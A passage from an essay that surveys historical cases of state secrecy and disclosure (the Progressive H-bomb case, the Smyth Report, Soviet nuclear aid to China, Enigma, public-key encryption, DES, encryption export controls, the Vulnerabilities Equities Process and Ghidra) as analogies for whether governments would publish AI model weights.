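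In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In March, a federal judge, Robert Warren, banned publication of the disputed material. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would restrict the magazine's freedom, whereas mistakenly allowing publication might help another country build the bomb. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were about past events and were not covered by a comparable statute.

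The ban lasted about six months. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article came out in November. The case is a weak precedent because the appeals court never ruled. It shows that a judge may put national security before publication when the possible harm is extreme and Congress has passed a law on the subject. It also shows that an injunction achieves little when others can work out the same secret.

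Patent secrecy orders raise the same constitutional problem, at least for private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls such orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain the speech of a private citizen or business. Courts have rarely had to decide whether the orders are constitutional. Few private inventors receive one, and Nestor notes that those who do may lose the right to bring a free-speech claim once the government lifts the order. She proposes letting inventors keep that right.

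### Are model weights speech?

Morland's article explained an idea, and a reader would still have needed a nuclear industry to use it. A person can learn almost nothing from reading a file of weights, but anyone with a suitable computer can run it immediately. Publishing weights could therefore cause harm more directly, and it is harder to defend as free speech.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) bases his case on the argument that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. A 2025 legal analysis, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

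Those who argue that weights are protected speech cite past cases in which courts treated software as speech, including disputes over exporting encryption code. Several groups that wrote to the NTIA wanted the same protection for weights. One of them, the Abundance Institute, compared weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because both communicate information to a computer. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If courts agreed, a ban would face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that it has a compelling reason and that the ban restricts no more speech than necessary.

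For a general-purpose model, Rozenshtein's distinction seems the stronger argument, because people download weights to use them and hardly ever to read them. But it isn't conclusive, because researchers do study weights to learn how models work. Even Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which denies that a chatbot's answers are communication between humans, accepts that weights may have some constitutional protection. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, expects the courts to decide the issues raised by the June 2026 letter and asks who besides the AI companies would have the right to sue.

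A government that won this argument would still have to act in time. Officials knew about Morland's article before it went to print, but a company can upload a model without warning, and an injunction does little once people have copied the file. Prevention would require a law that makes developers obtain permission first. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests the approval systems for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants as templates. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. When American cities and states licensed films, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. Similar rules for AI would give officials little time to assess a model they did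 not understand. China's government restricts technology exports through an official catalogue and need not worry that a court will strike down its rules as unconstitutional.

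## Nuclear weapons: secrecy, partial disclosure and help to allies

Governments have made different decisions at different times about sharing nuclear knowledge, although the atomic bomb is the precedent people cite most often when they predict that governments will keep advanced AI secret. The United States published an account of its bomb project six days after destroying Hiroshima, stopped sharing nuclear information with its closest ally a year later, and opened much of its reactor research to the world in the 1950s. The Soviet Union helped China develop a bomb, then withdrew its help. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, similarly divides the story into the wartime birth of secrecy, a Cold War system and later challenges to it.

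### The physicists' silence

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that a chain reaction might power a weapon, and early in 1939 he asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on the subject. No government had told him to do this; he was afraid that Hitler would get the weapon first. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* describes how this fear caused tension among scientists.

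Szilard's appeal failed. That spring Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris published evidence that fission releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs, and others followed. A second attempt in 1940 worked much better. American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which could ask authors to delay publication. Authors lost little by agreeing, because the journals recorded the date of each paper and could print it after the war.

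In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American articles on fission had disappeared from the journals. He took their absence as a clue and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account of it. The government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

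According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the secret laboratories and factories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. It also outlined how the project had produced the two bomb materials, enriched uranium and plutonium. It left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, and did not mention implosion, the method used to set off the Nagasaki bomb by squeezing plutonium with explosives.

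The Smyth Report left out the hard parts. Iraq tried to enrich uranium by several methods from 1981 to 1991 and failed repeatedly, long after the physics had entered the textbooks. But the report's readers did learn that a bomb was possible and which general approaches had worked, which could save a rival from some dead ends.

Officials published the report partly because they thought citizens of a democracy should know what their government had built. They also had a security reason. Thousands of scientists were about to return to universities, where colleagues and reporters would question them. Officials used the report to tell them what they could discuss and to warn them not to go further. Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, sees a tension between openness and secrecy in the report. He says of a government explaining its new weapon so soon after using it, "I can think of no other parallel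 situation in history".

The Smyth Report was released voluntarily, but it is more like a technical paper about an AI model than like the model's weights, because a state that read it still had to do nearly all the work of building a bomb.

### The 1946 Act and the break with Britain

Permanent secrecy was not inevitable in 1945, according to a Physics World review of Wellerstein's book. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that the United Nations control nuclear research, weapons production and stocks of bomb material. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study of Soviet nuclear aid to China, recounts that Moscow was unwilling to give up its right to a bomb and made a counterproposal, and the talks became a long quarrel.

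Congress meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. It set up the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered making nuclear weapons, producing their materials and using those materials for power. Under ordinary classification, information is public unless an official decides to restrict it. Restricted Data, the category at issue in the *Progressive* case, was secret from creation until an official decided to release it, so it stayed secret if officials were cautious or slow.

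The Act also stopped the United States from sharing this information with other countries, including Britain. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to cooperate on the bomb, and in 1944 to continue cooperating after the war. Few members of Congress knew about these agreements when they voted on the Act.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The American ban delayed Britain and raised its costs but did not stop it, partly because British scientists had taken home what they learned during the war. By the time of the British test, the Soviet Union, with help from spies, had ended the American monopoly.

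### Why Washington reopened some of it

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. This became the Atoms for Peace programme. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let American companies own reactors and let the government share civil nuclear technology with other countries. In August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret until recently.

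Secrecy had become less valuable because the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so hiding basic reactor physics denied them little. American firms also hoped to sell reactors, and both superpowers wanted influence over countries that would need a supplier. The Soviet Union had made its own offer in January 1955, promising China and several East European states research reactors, particle accelerators and nuclear material. In March 1956, eleven socialist countries agreed to create a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Under its rules, the institute would share its results with every member.

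Both governments meant to open up civil nuclear technology and keep weapons technology secret, but the two overlap. Matthew Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* finds that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, because the help gave them trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy. China's leaders planned to use civil help for weapons. They approved a weapons programme on 15 January 1955, two days before Moscow announced its offer of peaceful aid.

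Research on controlled fusion, which aims to generate power by joining light atoms, was easier to release. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had each done this research in secret, partly because a fusion reactor might also produce bomb material. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, described Soviet fusion research in a lecture at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. The United States and Britain declassified their own work in 1958, in time for a second Geneva conference. They had no lead to protect, because a rival had already disclosed similar research and nobody had a machine close to working.

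The agreement that the United States and Britain signed in July 1958 was different because it covered weapons. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which suggested that Soviet rockets could soon reach American cities. The US government wanted its allies' scientists to work with its own. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the same year. Congress changed the law to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress independently, a condition that only Britain met.

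Britain regained American help after showing that it could build nuclear weapons without it. By then the United States had less to withhold, and Britain had knowledge to offer in return. None of the information they exchanged became public. From the 1970s the United States also gave secret technical guidance to France, which already had its own nuclear weapons.

### Soviet help to China

Stalin offered his allies the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons but would not help them build their own. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, changed this policy in stages. When Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that China was already under Soviet protection and should spend its money on the economy, but he offered a small research reactor.

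Shen and Xia, who draw on Chinese archives and interviews, attribute these concessions to politics in Moscow. Khrushchev was competing for the Soviet leadership in 1954 and wanted Mao's support. In June 1957 rivals in his party nearly removed him, and Mao backed him. On 15 October the two governments signed an agreement for the Soviet Union to supply uranium enrichment equipment, missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints.

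Even then, Moscow held back its best technology. Its experts could explain only a 1951 bomb design, and each could lecture only on the part they had worked on. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced bomb and refused to hand over technical material on nuclear submarines. The R-2 missile that China received had already left Soviet service. Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's missile programme, concluded that the Soviets wanted to stay well ahead and were passing on outdated equipment. In the terms used earlier for AI models, this was selective transfer of an older version.

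Secrecy also made the help less useful. A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership described advisers who had never learned what they were allowed to disclose. Afraid of punishment, they kept quiet or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers.

Sino-Soviet relations worsened in summer 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. During the fighting, an American-made Sidewinder missile fell on Chinese territory without exploding. The Soviets asked for it, and the Chinese delayed for months, then sent it badly reassembled and without its heat sensor. Khrushchev now doubted that Mao could be trusted with nuclear weapons, and the bomb model never arrived. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for it, then complained that the room was insecure. According to a later Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway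 wagons for about half a year, pending an order.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party's Central Committee wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery. It said that Western governments might abandon talks on banning nuclear tests if they learned of the transfer. The Committee promised to reconsider in two years and argued that China would not need the designs until it had produced its own bomb material. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant this as a warning, since other military aid continued for some time. But after the two leaderships quarrelled that October, Moscow tightened its restrictions, and the last Soviet nuclear specialists left China in August 1960.

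They took important blueprints with them. The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. Nine were complete, and another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials. But Moscow could not take back what the Chinese had learned. A former head of the Institute of Physics in Beijing said its nuclear specialists had increased from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model a blunder because it came too late to stop the programme and cost Moscow its leverage.

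How much Soviet aid helped China is still disputed. Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without it. The essay *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* claims that the aid held China back in the longer term, citing promises that Moscow broke or left vague. The broken promises caused delays, but they are weak evidence that China would have moved faster without equipment, training or enrichment technology from abroad.

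### Kroenig's count of nuclear assistance

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig looked for a general pattern in such transfers. He counted only "sensitive" nuclear assistance, which he defined in *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) as any of the following:

- help in designing or building nuclear weapons
- a significant quantity of weapons-grade material
- help in building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, if they could produce weapons-grade material.

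Kroenig's definition excludes research reactors, scientific exchanges, uranium prospecting and missiles, so it leaves out most of what China received before the 1957 agreement. He required at least two sources to confirm each case. He found that six suppliers had given help that met the definition to 12 countries by 2000.

| Supplier | Recipients | Recipients known to have got a bomb design |
|---|---|---|
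| France | Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Egypt | Israel |
| China | Pakistan, Iran, Algeria | Pakistan |
| Pakistan | Iran, Libya, North Korea | Libya |
| Soviet Union | China | None |
| Italy | Iraq | None |
| West Germany | Brazil | None |

To find out why states give this help, Kroenig also needed cases where they could have given it but did not. According to IGERT, a training programme that supported his doctoral research, he treated every non-nuclear state as a possible recipient in his data for 1951 to 2000. In *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), he concludes that a supplier's strategic position matters most and finds no support for explanations based on money.

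Kroenig (2010) set out his reasoning in a talk, also titled *Exporting the Bomb*, at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. A country that could invade another loses that option, and the ability to threaten it, once the other has nuclear weapons. A country too weak to invade loses nothing of the kind and may even gain if the new weapons restrain a stronger rival. He therefore expects help to be more likely when

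- the supplier is weak relative to the recipient, in the sense that it could not send an army there
- the two share an enemy
- the supplier does not depend on a superpower that would object.

France's help to Israel fits this pattern well. France had no prospect of invading Israel, had fought alongside it against Egypt in 1956, and was more willing than most American allies to defy the United States. From 1959, France helped Israel build a plant for extracting plutonium and gave it a weapon design. By the time American intelligence understood the programme, the United States could do little to stop it.

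The Soviet case fits Kroenig's theory badly, because the Soviet Union was a superpower with a long land border with China and so, by his logic, had much to lose from a Chinese bomb. He explains its help partly by a common enemy, saying Moscow feared an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. But the Soviet Union promised the help in October 1957, and in Shen and Xia's account the crisis turned Khrushchev against keeping that promise. The dates therefore support Shen and Xia's explanation of why he offered help, though Kroenig's theory is better at explaining why he withdrew it.

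Kroenig also estimated that sensitive assistance made a country about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb at any given time, after allowing for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received such assistance. The result held when he removed each of these three from the data in turn.

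With only nine successes, though, the estimated effect depends heavily on how a researcher measures the other variables. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler report in *Replication data for: Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation* that the effect disappears when they use broader measures of a country's capacity. Their criticism concerns what assistance achieves, so it does not undermine his findings about why states provide it.

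Kroenig studies only help to countries without nuclear weapons, so his list omits the American agreement with Britain, one of the closest nuclear partnerships in history. Including it would add the strongest state to the suppliers. This would not necessarily contradict his theory, since Britain already had a bomb and American help could not take away a military option that the United States had already lost. But treating his list as a count of all nuclear sharing would understate how much the great powers helped other countries.

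His 12 recipients are also all cases of selective transfer, so they say nothing in favour of publication.

### What stayed secret

No government is known to have published a complete, working design for a nuclear weapon. Kroenig wrote in 2009 that designs for implosion bombs and uranium enrichment plants were still not publicly available. In the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons were built, states have shared such knowledge only with a few chosen partners.

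The US government has published a great deal about its nuclear weapons program. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* says the information on its Manhattan Project history site has long been available in any major university library. Between 1993 and 1997, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary ran an Openness Initiative that revealed past nuclear tests and the size of the plutonium stockpile. A Federation of American Scientists review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy considers the initiative the largest break in that secrecy since the Smyth Report, and thinks the book gives it too little attention. O'Leary acted after the Cold War, when much of this information had lost its military value.

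Some secrets came out against the government's wishes. One source for the *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb was an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb (Wilson 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*).

Nuclear secrecy was therefore not total, but states with the bomb kept the means of making it from the public even after several rivals had it. This fits poorly with the simple rule given earlier, that a state gains little from secrecy once its rivals have caught up. The rule can still explain the behaviour if helping yet more countries, or terrorists, is dangerous enough. An AI model's weights are the finished product, so the closest nuclear comparison is the weapon design, which stayed secret, rather than the reactor physics that governments presented at Geneva.

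## Codebreaking, encryption and software flaws

A method for reading a cipher, or a program that encrypts messages, costs almost nothing to copy, and a competent person with a copy can use it. Model weights are similar, whereas a country that obtains a nuclear weapon design still needs uranium, factories and engineers. Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), have kept some of these methods and programs secret for decades, lost control of others and given a few away.

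### Why Enigma stayed secret until 1974

In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels changed the code with every letter. Polish mathematicians had broken an early version in the 1930s. In July 1939, weeks before Germany invaded Poland, they gave their methods to Britain and France. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on this work and read German messages for most of the war. The Allies called this intelligence Ultra, a name they also used for intelligence from any other important enemy cipher, according to a book review on the CIA's website.

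Britain had learned from its own mistakes how easily it could lose such a source. In 1923 Winston Churchill revealed in a book that Britain had read German naval codes during the First World War, and three years later the German navy adopted Enigma. In 1927 British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament, and Moscow then switched to a cipher that is unbreakable when used correctly.

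After 1945 the government therefore controlled what historians could write. In 1948 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which coordinates British intelligence, agreed guidelines on how official historians should protect the secret. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025) quotes a July 1960 letter in which GCHQ worried about wartime files now old enough to go to the public archives.

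Britain kept its breaking of Enigma secret after Germany's defeat mainly because other countries still used similar machines. Governments that learned how Bletchley Park had beaten Enigma might have replaced their own. Britain also used a similar machine. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, Robert Hannigan (2016) said that Britain used Typex, an improved derivative of Enigma, for some years after the war. A popular story holds that Britain gave captured Enigmas to friendly governments and read their messages, but there is little documentary evidence for this. Some officials also feared that Germans would use news of the codebreaking to claim they had not lost fairly.

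The secret came out in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a retired officer who had helped to distribute Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret*. The historian Harold Deutsch said the book caused the most sweeping sensation of any historical revelation, and was astonished that people had speculated so little about Allied codebreaking before. The government could have prosecuted Winterbotham under the Official Secrets Act but let the book appear, so this was a permitted release. By then leading states had moved on to electronic ciphers.

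The government released the technical details much more slowly. It began releasing the decoded messages in 1977, but the files on the codebreakers' work remained closed, so Gordon Welchman, a senior Bletchley Park codebreaker, had to write his 1982 memoir from memory. GCHQ held back its detailed report on breaking another German cipher, Lorenz, until 2000.

### Public-key encryption, invented twice

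Until the 1970s, encryption was essentially limited to governments, according to a lecture published by the Blavatnik School of Government (2021). The sender and the recipient also needed the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely before they could communicate. This was expensive and difficult for armed forces with thousands of radios.

Public-key encryption removes the problem by using two keys. The recipient publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other secret to decrypt it.

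In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis describes how he thought of this at GCHQ. He had assumed, like everyone else, that secure communication required a shared secret. He then found a wartime Bell Telephone report on a scheme in which the recipient of a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper hears only the noise. Ellis realised that the recipient could take part in the encryption, and in January 1970 he proved that this was also possible for written messages. His proof used look-up tables far too large to build.

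In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, based on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers somebody has multiplied together. A toy example shows how it works:

1. The recipient chooses the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33.
2. The recipient publishes 33 and an exponent, 3.
3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
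4. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

The secret exponent, 7, works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate this exponent. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time.

In January 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method. He later found a simpler version that lets two people create a shared key over an open line. Outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a key-sharing scheme almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the method now called RSA, which differs from Cocks's only in detail.

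GCHQ said nothing for another 20 years. It released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after he died (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel. Hannigan did not publish copies of the original 1970 papers until 2016.

Ellis attributed the delay to the nature of the work. Most scientists want to publish first, he wrote, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. He said agencies normally reveal a secret only once they are sure that keeping it brings no further benefit. This test is stricter than the earlier rule, which weighs the benefits of secrecy against those of publication, because an agency that is unsure keeps even a worthless secret.

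The secrecy seems to have gained Britain little. Hannigan said the cost of computing made early development difficult and the internet later made the technology essential. So the invention's main use did not exist when GCHQ made it, and was later created by people outside government. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* says that Ellis met Diffie in 1982 and told him, "you did more with it than we did".

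### A published cipher with a secret design

The American government published the whole algorithm for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and other businesses, but withheld the reasons for its design. IBM designed the cipher, with technical advice from the NSA, after a banking customer asked it to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. The government adopted the cipher as a national standard in 1977.

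One of those reasons was differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers that IBM's team knew by 1974. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way, has both encrypted with the same unknown key, and compares the results. The method works because the comparison cancels out the key. At each stage, DES combines parts of the message with parts of the key using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, the messages 1010 and 0110 differ by 1100. Combined with the key 0011, they become 1001 and 0101, which still differ by 1100.

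The cipher then passes the bits through look-up tables called S-boxes, which turn some differences into others more often than chance would. An attacker who traces the most likely differences through all 16 rounds can work out parts of the key. IBM chose the S-boxes to keep this bias as small as possible.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Don Coppersmith (1994) writes that his team decided, after discussions with the NSA, not to publish the reasons for the design of DES. Publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and so weakened the American advantage in cryptography. The secrecy led many people to suspect that the designers had hidden a weakness in DES.

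Two Israeli researchers found the attack independently in the late 1980s. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, showed that the attack could in theory break the full DES cipher faster than trying every key, but only if the attacker got the target to encrypt about 140 trillion chosen messages. Other ciphers were much easier to break this way, and almost any change to the structure of DES made it weaker. IBM's team did not admit that it had known of the attack until after this work appeared, 18 years after the team's own discovery. Coppersmith would not tell Biham and Shamir whether it was the strongest attack the IBM team knew.

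With DES, the public therefore got a strong product, while the government and its contractor kept the knowledge behind it secret. A developer that publishes a model's weights but keeps its training methods private does something similar.

### Export controls on encryption

The NSA was much less relaxed about encryption it had not approved. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the organisers of academic conferences that talks on cryptography might break arms export law. The next year the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a University of Wisconsin professor's cipher, but lifted it within months after protests.

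The government's main tool was export control. It classed most encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the licence usually depended on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try a trillion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take the following times:

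| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | About one second |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72,000 trillion | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10 billion billion years |

From 1992 the US government readily approved exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys. American companies therefore sold strong versions at home and weak ones abroad. In 1995 a French student broke the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's web browser in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations.

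Software was hard to control once it was on the internet. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary users strong public-key encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The export controls looked arbitrary because they did not cover printed code. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a cryptography textbook containing source code without a licence, but that he needed one to export the same code on a disk. PGP's supporters later printed its source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into computers.

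Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of the appeals court agreed by two to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the constitutional question remained unresolved.

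### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient export list. Companies could export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones to banks and some other industries. In January 2000 it let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a one-time review. It also let developers post source code publicly if they notified the government.

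One explanation is that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The count probably makes the controls look less effective than they were. Most people used only the encryption built into popular American software, so weakening that encryption still made eavesdropping easier.

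Industry pressure is part of the reason this was no longer enough. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. By 1999, more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Weak keys also became embarrassing. In July 1998, a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

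The courts probably mattered less. The government made its first two concessions before any appeals court had ruled, and Karn lost his case in a lower court. Bernstein's victory in 1999 may have encouraged officials to lift controls on source code in particular, since another ruling against the government could have struck down the licensing system.

Foreign supply and the growth of online commerce together seem to be the best explanation. Under the earlier rule, exclusivity became less valuable while the gains from release increased. The agencies may also have found other ways to read messages. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 described efforts to influence encryption standards and secretly weaken commercial products.

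The change counts as a permitted release because the government had the power to restrict these exports and had used it for years. The change did not require the NSA to publish its own best ciphers, some of which remain classified.

### How the government decides whether to reveal a flaw

Both agencies also look for flaws in other people's software. A "zero-day" is a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An agency that finds one can use it to break into computers, or it can tell the maker so that the flaw gets fixed. The fix protects users who install it, but the agency can then no longer use the flaw to get into their computers.

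The United States created a formal review for these decisions in 2010, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, it works as follows:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They include the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department.
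3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they cannot agree, the review board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw.

The board can also share a flaw with selected organisations or limit how agencies use it. Agencies need not submit flaws to the board if they buy them under a non-disclosure agreement or receive them from foreign governments under certain agreements.

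The process was largely unused for its first few years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws then, and only internally. In January 2014 Obama made disclosure the default, and a 2017 charter said that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". A president can change this policy because it is not a law.

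In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, concluded that under government policy the NSA should almost certainly have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about flaws in their products. In 2017 the group released a tool for attacking Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Keeping the flaw secret had delayed the harm but did not prevent it, because the tool was a file that could be stolen.

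### What the 91 per cent figure leaves out

In November 2015 the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, said that the agency disclosed about 91 per cent of the previously unknown software flaws it found, as Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) reported. The other 9 per cent included flaws that vendors had already fixed and flaws the agency kept secret for national security reasons, according to HotHardware's *NSA Claims It Discloses 91 Percent of Security Vulnerabilities Found*.

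The NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them, according to current and former officials cited by Reuters (The Japan Times, 2015). A flaw that the agency exploits for three years and then reports still counts as disclosed. The NSA's disclosure figure also covers only flaws that entered its internal review, as pointed out by the EFF, a digital rights group that sued to see the review's charter.

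In a hypothetical example, an agency reviews 100 flaws and discloses 91. If it has another 50 that it bought under non-disclosure agreements, it has disclosed only 61 per cent of the total. This percentage also counts every flaw equally, however useful it is. If each of the 91 was worth one unit to the agency's hackers and each of the nine it kept was worth 50, the agency disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws it reviewed but only 17 per cent of their value.

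The first official yearly count appeared as the Biden administration was ending. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Twenty-nine were new to the process, and the board had previously decided to withhold the other ten, about a quarter of the total. The government did not report how many flaws it kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from the count. The government also doesn't know how many of the 39 flaws the makers have fixed.

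The NSA may be keeping only a small number of software flaws secret. In 2016 Healey estimated that it added fewer than ten a year to its collection, according to IBTimes UK. But a handful of flaws in widely used software could give an agency access to millions of computers, so even an accurate count would not show how much access the withheld flaws provided.

AI is now making software flaws easier to find, so an agency gains less by keeping one secret, because others are more likely to find it too. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the expected surge in discoveries requires changes to how the government keeps flaws for its own operations. In 2026 the Trump administration set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI developers and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing flaws (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*).

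Even a reliable disclosure rate would be a poor guide to whether governments would publish AI models. When an agency reports a flaw to the software's maker, the repair stops everyone, including the agency, from exploiting it, whereas publishing a model's weights gives the capability to everyone.

### Ghidra, a tool the NSA gave away

In March 2019 the NSA released Ghidra, a free program it had developed for its own analysts. Ghidra converts a program's machine instructions into something close to the code a programmer wrote. Analysts use it to study viruses and look for flaws in software. The agency soon published Ghidra's source code too, so anyone can copy and modify it.

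The NSA owned Ghidra and released it voluntarily. The agency had done this before, when it declassified a cipher called Skipjack in 1998 and released security software for the Linux operating system in 2000. It hoped that outsiders would improve Ghidra and that students would learn it before applying for jobs at the agency.

The NSA gave up little in return. WikiLeaks had revealed Ghidra's existence in 2017, and analysts around the world already used IDA Pro, a commercial program that did much the same job but could cost thousands of dollars. Publishing Ghidra made this kind of analysis cheaper without revealing which flaws the agency had used the tool to find.

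## Advantages that states sold, shared or opened: machinery, radar, jet engines and GPS

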